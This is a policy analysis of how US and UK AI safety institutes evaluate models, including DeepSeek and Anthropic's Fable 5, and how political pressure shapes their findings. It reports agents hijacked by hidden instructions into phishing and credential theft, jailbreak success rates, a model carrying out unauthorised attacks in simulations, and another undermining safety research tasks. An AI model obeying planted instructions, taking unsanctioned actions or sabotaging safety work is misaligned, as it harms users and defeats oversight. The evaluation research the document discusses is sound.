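| Biological risk | Whether models could help develop weapons | In its remit, but its GLM-5.2 report tested only safeguards | UK AISI, probably CAISI |
| Cyber risk | Hacking ability, including simulated attacks on networks | Hacking ability, alongside a classified process run by other agencies | Either |
| Loss of control | Cheating and unsanctioned actions | A research priority, with no published assessment of a named model | UK AISI, in part |
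| Safeguards | Ways around them | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking | Either |
| Internal use of models | No published examination | No published examination | **Nobody in either government** |
| Company governance | No published examination | No published examination | **Nobody in either government** |

In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive biology questions and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gives wrong instructions would score as badly as one that gives working ones. This is a reasonable way to test refusals, but it wouldn't show whether a redacted claim about how much a model helps a novice is true.

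Internal use means what a company does with its own models before or without releasing them, such as letting them write its code, run its experiments or monitor one another. The 2023 British paper said that evaluations might track whether AI systems can help build more powerful ones. Such evaluations would measure what a model can do, but a system card's redacted passage might concern what the company already lets it do, with what permissions and under whose supervision. Testing the model would not reveal this, so an attester would need access logs and conversations with staff.

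Claims about a developer's governance raise the same problem. Suppose a developer states that its safety team approved a release but redacts the reasons. To check the claim, an official would have to read internal messages and ask the team whether anyone overruled it. Neither institute has a mandate to do this, and neither gained one when it was renamed. The EU's AI Office could probably demand some of the relevant documents, but it hasn't publicly vouched for any developer's account of its internal decisions.

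The 2025 instructions focused both institutes on dangers that testers can measure by running a model. This was already their strength, and the focus makes technical sense. But outsiders have no way apart from the institutes to check redacted information about how a company behaves, because they can't rerun a company's decision as they can a benchmark.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

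CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek shows how a political instruction can lead to technically serious work. According to NIST, the evaluation responded directly to the AI Action Plan. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

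The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested the security of R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model. Agents based on it were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

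CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

In his accompanying statement, Lutnick gave credit to the President's plan and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He also said the results showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

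Press coverage added errors, one overstating the American models' lead and one understating it. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that the American companies won every test, but NIST had written "almost every benchmark". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* said that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more than a comparable American model. CAISI had found that the American model cost 35% less, which would make DeepSeek's about 54% more expensive.

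### Testing the criticisms

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a "political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford builds "uncensored" models, which refuse few or no requests, so a report that treats weak refusals as a security flaw also criticizes Hartford's own work. Several of the essay's objections still deserve an answer.

Hartford complained that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with other open models, which often have weaker safeguards than closed ones. This is wrong as stated, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight American model. But the objection has some merit, because NIST's announcement combines the American models' responses to jailbreaks into one figure. Readers therefore can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open. Results for Meta's Llama or France's Mistral, both of which Hartford names as missing,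 would have helped.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report shows a related problem more clearly. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' extra filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded files on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai adds to its online service. CAISI warned that tests of the online service might give different results. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between an American service and a Chinese model it would run itself, but it favours the American side as a comparison of how well the models were trained to refuse. If CAISI ran DeepSeek's models the same way in 2025, the 94% and 8% figures have the same weakness.

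The jailbreak figure may also overstate the practical danger, because a jailbroken model can respond without saying anything useful. CAISI's later tests measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, and for GLM-5.2 the jailbreaks often reduced it. The announcement of the DeepSeek results gives only the share of requests that got a response. It also gives "12 times more likely" without the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether the rise was from 1% to 12% or from 5% to 60%.

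Hartford was right that the published findings include no evidence of backdoors or spying. Running DeepSeek's models on one's own computer, as the essay suggests, stops prompts from going to servers in China. But it doesn't prevent hijacking, because the malicious instructions arrive in the emails and web pages that the agent reads, so a locally run agent can still send someone's passwords to an attacker.

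Hartford said that CAISI gave no method for its claim that DeepSeek cost more per token (tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers charge). But NIST's claim was about the cost of reaching similar performance across 13 benchmarks, and a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses many of them. The claim's weakness is that CAISI compared DeepSeek with a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, then one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The finding shows that a buyer could pay less than with DeepSeek for similar performance, but it is little evidence about American prices in general.

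The objection about political bias is the strongest, because the test can't show that American models are neutral. CAISI also asked the American models its questions about party narratives, so the fourfold difference is a real comparison and can show that DeepSeek leans towards Beijing. But CAISI had no matching list of American government narratives, and the Action Plan hadn't called for one.

Later results also make the bias look less uniform than officials and commentators suggest. NIST reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The model was also less censored in English than DeepSeek's R1-0528. These results are hard to reconcile with Just Security's claim that ideological alignment is deepening "with every new Chinese model" in Mandarin, English and other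 languages.

Finally, Hartford objected to the private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. CAISI has to withhold the questions so that developers can't train on them. But like a developer that redacts its system card, it is then holding back evidence for a legitimate reason and asking readers to trust its summary. The usual remedy is a second tester, which CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro partly provides.

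### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, covered capability and cost but included no results on hijacking, jailbreaks or censorship. DeepSeek had reported that the model was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
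|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
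| Three mathematics contests | School competition problems | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |

To get from these scores to "eight months", CAISI used a model from educational testing called item response theory. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each student an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

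> probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted ability to a points scale on which an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are roughly 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

A single ability score doesn't suit V4 Pro, because its performance varies widely by subject. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but trailed it badly on hacking. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so two tests on which V4 Pro did poorly carried two-fifths of the weight. CAISI had also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. The weighting is defensible, since mathematics tests on which every model scores above 90% don't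 separate the leaders. But "eight months behind" is an average across subjects, and the true gap ranges from almost nothing in some to more than eight months in others.

CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and the record gives some evidence that it didn't pick tests because DeepSeek would fail them. Five of the nine benchmarks predate V4 Pro, since CAISI referred readers to the September 2025 report for their descriptions. The three on which V4 Pro trailed most are among the other four, which weakens this evidence. However, eight of the nine reappeared in the GLM-5.2 report two months later, so CAISI doesn't seem to choose a new set for each model.

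GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek's V4 Pro by 34 points on the private PortBench, compared with 7 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. The difference could arise because DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known public tests or because PortBench is unfair to it. ARC-AGI-2 provides an outside check on PortBench because it comes from a private foundation rather than the government, and GPT-5.5 led by 33 points there. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly.

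The cost results are the best sign that politics didn't shape the measurements. This time CAISI explained how it chose its American reference model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. That largely reversed the 2025 finding, in DeepSeek's favour, and CAISI listed it among its key findings. The measured American lead has also shrunk. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in cyber. CAISI probably wouldn't have volunteered either result if it were under orders to show that American AI dominates.

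### The choice of target and the words around it

The choice of Chinese models was political in that the President's plan ordered it. But governments have a legitimate interest in foreign technology that their citizens are downloading, and downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the September evaluation. The order was also public, so readers could allow for it.

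Lutnick's claim that relying on foreign AI is dangerous might be true, but CAISI's results don't establish it for foreign AI in general, because they concerned one Chinese company. A British or French model might have resisted hijacking as well as Opus 4 did. The page on V4 Pro, by contrast, quotes no politician and reports the findings in the same flat tone whichever side they favour.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is the more encouraging precedent for an attestation. DeepSeek had published selected results that made the model look two months behind the leaders. CAISI ran other tests and publicly reported that the selection was flattering. Developers make the same kind of selection when they summarise hundreds of results in a system card. CAISI evidently has the skills to check such a selection, though it has publicly used them only on Chinese companies.

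Politics reportedly also delayed the first DeepSeek results. A former official who was at the State Department at the time recalls in the Just Security article that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. This is a single account, from someone who wants tougher restrictions on Chinese AI. If it is accurate, even findings that suited the administration had to wait for political approval.

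## How favouring or punishing particular companies affects the institutes

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had an obvious interest in DeepSeek doing badly, and readers of CAISI's evaluations can allow for that. His department's attitude to American developers is harder to allow for because it differs between companies and can change within weeks. The department forced Anthropic's newest models off the market on 12 June 2026 and had let them return by the end of the month.

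### Departments that both promote AI and test it

Commerce exists to help American business grow, and Transformer points out that this can conflict with CAISI's concern for safety. The department runs the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025 to sell bundles of American infrastructure, tools and models to allied countries. Companies that win a place get faster export licence reviews, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, decides which exports need a licence. Commerce therefore helps developers sell their models abroad, can block those sales, and employs the people who test the models.

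The Commerce Department has also become an investor. Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) lists an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel and $150 million in xLight, which develops lasers for chipmaking. It also lists $2 billion in nine quantum computing companies and $874 million in seven semiconductor companies, though Commerce announced both as letters of intent, which normally come before a final contract. NIST, the agency that contains CAISI, published the two announcements. Nvidia and AMD have reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in exchange for permission to export chips.

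These are mostly chip and quantum companies, not the developers whose models CAISI tests. President Trump has reportedly talked with the industry about the government taking stakes in private AI firms, but no details were public as of July 2026. A Senate bill, S. 4825, would require certain AI companies to give half their equity to a government-managed fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies might challenge it in court. If either idea were adopted, CAISI would be testing products whose commercial success made money for its own government.

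Britain's interest is less direct, since most of the developers that UK AISI tests are American. In February 2025, DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using its models in public services. OpenAI signed a similar one in July 2025, which also covered investment in British AI infrastructure, and Google DeepMind reached an agreement with the government that December. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda aren't legally binding. Both also mention cooperation with UK AISI, so the same document deals with attracting a company's investment and examining its models for dangers.

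A minister hoping for an OpenAI data centre would have reason to dislike a harsh report on an OpenAI model. But UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, so the memorandum evidently hasn't stopped the institute from publishing such findings.

In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million sovereign AI fund to support British start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. If one of those start-ups built a leading model, UK AISI would have to assess a company that its own government had funded. Until then, the fund gives ministers a mild reason to welcome bad news about American models, even though the memoranda give them a reason to want those models to do well.

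### What the access agreements allow

CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can test models before and after release, do joint research with the developers and work in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part. The companies get technical feedback and one main point of contact in government.

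By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It had published five assessments, three of them of Chinese models. The announcement lists the agreements' purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements and giving the government a clear understanding of AI, but does not mention informing the public.

In the same announcement, NIST said that CAISI had renegotiated its partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives. A few lines later, Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, praised "independent, rigorous measurement science". CAISI does make its own measurements instead of relying on the developers', which may be what Fall meant, but doing so doesn't make the centre independent of Lutnick.

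NIST's outline leaves out who may read or change a CAISI report before publication, and what happens if a developer withdraws. The detailed terms don't appear to be public. Some review by the developer would be reasonable, because a tester could accidentally reveal a trade secret. A right to block an unwelcome conclusion would be far more serious. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer can do either. Britain's memoranda are statements of intent, not testing contracts, so they don't settle these points for UK AISI.

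Rozen (2026) reported on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that an error message had replaced the Commerce Department's page about the new agreements. The link later redirected to CAISI's site. Commerce and the White House didn't immediately respond to questions about it. NIST's website carries the announcement, so the deletion hid little from the public.

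### What happens when a developer refuses

Anthropic may have declined to give UK AISI its latest model in September 2026 because of a request from the US government, though at first the company appeared to be avoiding scrutiny. In October, a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give UK AISI new models before release. The administration then dropped the request.

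That request may be why Anthropic refused, though the dates alone can't prove it. Either way, UK AISI's access depended on a foreign government as well as on the companies. A developer that had recently quarrelled with the White House would have had the strongest reason to comply.

Developers are legally free to refuse CAISI too. But in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary route in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic had discovered a month earlier that the bureau had such tools.

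### How a warning from Amazon took Fable offline

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. In February 2026 President Trump said the government would not do business with the company again, after Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. A federal judge blocked enforcement of his instruction in March. By April the White House chief of staff was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to discuss its Mythos model, according to Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

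On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a stronger model. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

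On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from both models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The administration blames Anthropic's attitude. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull Fable, and that the order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Axios' *They screwed us* describes a further grievance. Officials had threatened export controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic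 replied that the company had ended that access without needing a threat.

Anthropic, by contrast, says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source at the company told Axios that officials then gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, without details of the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the supposed jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report.

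Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report and also thought the government's response went far beyond what the report showed. But Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, and Amazon declined to discuss its talks with the government.

An attester could have been very useful here. Amazon's findings were hidden from the public, two parties with strong interests described them in opposite ways, and CAISI had the skills to judge them. CAISI would only have had to say whether Fable had done anything dangerous that older models couldn't. It said nothing publicly, and the press had reported three days earlier that it had halted publication.

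### What CAISI had found, and who listened

Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but officials relied on the NSA, and CAISI's own tests from a few days before the order had little influence. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that officials asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and that the agency believed someone could remove Fable's safeguards. A White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said this gave them "proof".

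Kessler gave Congress a different impression in July, testifying that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the Bureau of Industry and Security had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. Kessler also confirmed that there had been no interagency review, because the type of letter Lutnick sent doesn't require one.

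This is hard to reconcile with *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in which Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers called both the original and the improved safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If so, the order went against CAISI's view of the safeguards, and Kessler defended it by citing a centre whose findings didn't support it.

Kessler may only have been explaining who assesses models, without claiming that CAISI had recommended the order. CAISI and the NSA could also both have been right, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap. The dispute was about whether anything dangerous could get through such a gap.

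The public knows CAISI's verdict only as described by Anthropic, which doesn't say when CAISI reached it or describe the tests. By 30 June, Commerce needed a reason to lift the controls and Anthropic needed its customers back, so praise for the new safeguards suited both. CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is better evidence because it embarrassed CAISI's own department, but Anthropic had a strong incentive to report it as warmly as possible.

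Anthropic's documents also include a much less favourable result from UK AISI. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, notes a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that the system card placed this finding inconspicuously beneath a reassuring headline. The UK finding doesn't contradict CAISI's, which concerns protections against misuse rather than the model's own behaviour. But customers who read only the announcement of Fable's return would have seen the praise without learning of this result.

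### What Anthropic gave in return

Commerce let approved American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

Anthropic's own list of promises is more specific. It offered the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. This would help CAISI, which has a small budget, but a company under test would then supply some of the tester's computing power and could presumably withdraw it.

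Lutnick explained the return differently. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. He may have been borrowing the term from AI research, where it means that a model reliably does what people intend. Read literally, though, his phrase describes a much broader test than whether a safeguard works, and a politician would have to judge whether a model passed it.

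### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been cooperating with the administration for weeks, but the government restricted its next model too. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the advisers Lutnick had invited to co-manage CAISI, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

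Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving customers one at a time, and that the company planned to start with 20 partners. OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was milder. It described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

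CAISI's role was clearer in this case. It ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The model went on general release on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was right about the law. But Axios reported that Lutnick had spoken to Altman before the limited launch because he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. After what had happened to Anthropic twelve days earlier, it would have been risky in practice for OpenAI to treat the request as optional.

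CAISI published no result from its tests of GPT-5.6, and the White House denied that anyone had approved anything. But because OpenAI released the model after the tests, the public could easily have assumed that it had passed. Altman had hoped from the start to release it widely after a "couple of weeks", so OpenAI may only have been keeping to its plan.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
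| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Export controls | A request from two White House offices |
| Who could use the model meanwhile | Nobody at first, then approved US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |
| CAISI's reported role | Tested the model before the order, and the old and new safeguards | Tested the model before general release |
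| CAISI's published findings | None | None |

### Was Anthropic treated worse?

The comparison doesn't prove that the administration punished Anthropic for past disputes. OpenAI also faced restrictions, and an official told Axios that the government would apply the same standard to any model at Mythos's level. Fable was already in public use when Amazon called, so a gradual launch was no longer possible.

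Still, some of the officials' remarks were more about Anthropic's attitude than its safeguards. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak. If a company's tone can affect whether its model stays on sale, the testers know that their technical findings matter less than they should.

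House members from both parties had similar doubts, and asked in a letter why the government had restricted Anthropic and whether its rivals should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*). In August five Democratic senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to the Washington Examiner. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, and outsiders still can't tell.

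Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could also discourage developers from being transparent with the government about future models. Anthropic had let American officials test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and this didn't protect it. A rival might conclude that it should share less. Or it might decide to share more, because the companies that stayed closest to the White House in June came off better. CAISI would then gain access, but the companies granting it would be anxious to please the administration that controls CAISI.

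### Reading an assurance when favour shifts

Political interest can push an institute to vouch for a favoured company's inadequate evidence, or to withhold its assurance from a disfavoured company with adequate evidence. The earlier worked example, in which a reader starts out 70% confident that the withheld evidence is adequate, can show both effects. In the disfavoured company's case, which also uses invented figures, the institute vouches for only half of adequate cases and almost no inadequate ones.

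| The company's standing | Assures if adequate | Assures if inadequate | Belief after an assurance | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No political interest | 95% | 5% | 98% | 11% |
| Favoured | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Disfavoured | 50% | 1% | 99% | 54% |
| Reader can't tell which of the last two | 72.5% | 30.5% | 85% | 48% |

An assurance about a disfavoured company is very convincing, because the institute gave it despite pressure to refuse. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the institute refuses half of such companies' good cases. A reader who knows how a company stands with the government can correct for this. A reader who doesn't know is 85% confident in the company's claim after an assurance and 48% confident after a refusal, so the pressure has made both answers much less informative. These figures assume that the institute often gives in to pressure, and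 the staff of a real one might not.

Anthropic's standing with the US government changed repeatedly in 2026. The President banned it from government work in February, the White House was talking to it in April, and Commerce took its best models offline in June and restored them within three weeks. On 29 September it joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing the White House's accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). An evaluation that CAISI began in May could have started while the company was regaining favour, continued while officials were calling it reckless, and finished after Lutnick had welcomed it back. Readers would need to know both when CAISI reached its conclusions and when it published them.

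The accounts of June describe officials pressuring companies and bypassing the testers, not changing test results. CAISI's findings on Fable and GPT-5.6 stayed inside the government, so the best check would be for UK AISI to test the same models and publish its own results. The American request to keep new models from UK AISI was therefore very damaging while it lasted, whatever the motive.

Private auditors may soon offer another comparison with the institutes, because developers can drop them but ministers can't instruct them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

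## How regulators are protected from ministers, and what the protection is worth

UK AISI and CAISI have almost no legal protection from the politicians above them, while nuclear regulators, competition authorities and central banks often have a good deal, at least on paper. Since 2025, governments in Washington and London have tested how well that protection works.

### What each legal device blocks

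Legislators can insulate a regulator in several ways, and each stops a different kind of pressure.

| Legal device | Pressure it blocks | How politicians can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the leaders | Replacing them after an election or an unwelcome finding | Ask for a resignation, or wait for the term to end |
| Dismissal only for cause | Firing them over a decision | Ask for a resignation, or persuade a court that the limit is unlawful |
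| Own income, usually fees from industry | Cutting the budget as punishment | Control how the regulator may spend the money |
| No instructions on individual cases | Ordering a particular result | Issue general guidance that points the same way |
| Duty to publish | Burying a finding | Narrow what the regulator examines |

"For cause" means that the leader must have done something wrong to be removed. American statutes typically list "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds, and disagreeing with the President isn't one of them.

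Most of these protections are weak alone. A ban on ministerial instructions does little if the minister can replace officials who ignore hints. Fee income can also replace dependence on ministers with dependence on industry, since a nuclear regulator funded by reactor owners has some reason to want reactors to stay open.

For an institute that vouches for withheld information, a legal duty to publish is probably the most important protection. It removes the decision about whether to publish, whereas the other protections shield the person who makes that decision. Under such a duty, a halt like the one the White House imposed on CAISI would have broken the law, and readers could treat an institute's silence as a warning.

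### Why a government would tie its own hands

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that politicians give up control of regulators to make their own promises believable. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, tested this idea on European regulators.

Gilardi borrows an example from the economists Kydland and Prescott. A government doesn't want houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People expect its preferences to change once families are living there, so they build anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

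A promise of honest attestation has the same weakness. A minister can sincerely promise that the national institute will report bad evidence about any developer, but keeping that promise becomes harder when the evidence concerns a national champion, a home company whose success the government treats as a national interest. Readers expect this and discount the institute's assurances from the start. The promise would be more believable if someone the minister can't control decided what to report.

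Governments may also want to bind their successors. Gilardi cites an account of British telecoms reform in which Conservative leaders favoured independent regulators because a Labour government would find them harder to capture.

The study covered 106 regulators in 17 countries and seven fields. Regulators of utilities were on average about twice as independent as those of food, medicines and the environment. Gilardi's explanation is that a company can't take back a power line once it has built one, so investors need reassurance from governments before they commit their money. Governments are under less pressure to reassure consumers.

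That is discouraging for AI. Testing models for dangers looks more like food safety than like electricity, because the people who need reassurance are members of the public with no investment to withhold. A government might still care about reassuring them if distrust kept people from using AI, but the incentive is weaker. The study shows only where governments grant independence, and Gilardi points out that it can't show whether independence makes anyone believe a regulator.

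### Two bodies that promoted what they policed

In two well-known cases, a government separated promotion from regulation after the public stopped trusting a body that did both.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that the worst reactor accident might kill about 3,400 people. Scientists updated the estimate in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then planned and got a much higher figure. The AEC didn't publish it, and it became public only in 1973. Hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973 also revealed that some of the AEC's experts doubted the systems would work.

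Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. It gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and responsibility for research and development to a separate agency, which the Department of Energy later absorbed. Congress acted partly out of distrust, but after the 1973 oil embargo it also wanted an agency devoted to new energy sources.

The AEC already had much of the legal protection described above. Its five commissioners served fixed terms, and by law the President could remove them only for cause. They needed no order to withhold the accident estimate, because publishing it would have hurt the industry they were supposed to build up. Protection from the President doesn't help much when the conflict of interest comes from the commissioners' own duties.

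In the British case, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible both for farming and for much of food safety when vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. In 1989 an expert working party judged the risk to humans remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. For years, ministers and officials repeated that the risk was remote and left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably caused a new and fatal human brain disease.

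The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. It also rejected the charge that the ministry had a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. But the government had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that it ran what the inquiry called a "campaign of reassurance", which was a mistake. When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed and stopped believing official statements about other risks too. The inquiry also found that government vets had restricted information about the disease in the first half of 1987, which slowed efforts to learn how far it had spread.

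Staff who honestly think a model is safe might leave out an awkward result or a caveat because they expect people to misread it. This seems a more likely way for an AI institute to go wrong than a minister dictating a false statement.

Parliament had by then created the Food Standards Agency (FSA), which opened in April 2000. Its main legal purpose is to protect consumers, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers instead of agriculture ministers. It may publish the advice it gives to ministers, so it doesn't need permission to contradict a reassuring minister. But a later government could still shrink the agency, and in 2010 ministers took back its responsibility for nutrition policy in England and much of its work on food labelling.

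### The White House and the independent agencies

President Trump's order of February 2025, published by the Federal Register (2025), set out to put so-called independent agencies under presidential supervision. It worked around most of the devices in the table without repealing any of them:

- Agencies must send significant new rules to the White House for review before publishing them.
- The White House budget office can stop an agency from spending money on a particular activity, as far as the law allows.
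- Each agency must create a White House liaison post, to be filled by a political appointee.
- The President's and Attorney General's opinions on the law bind every employee.

The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order's spending provision would be the most worrying for a body that vouches for withheld developer information, because an official could prevent an unwelcome evaluation by declining to fund it, before it produced any findings to suppress.

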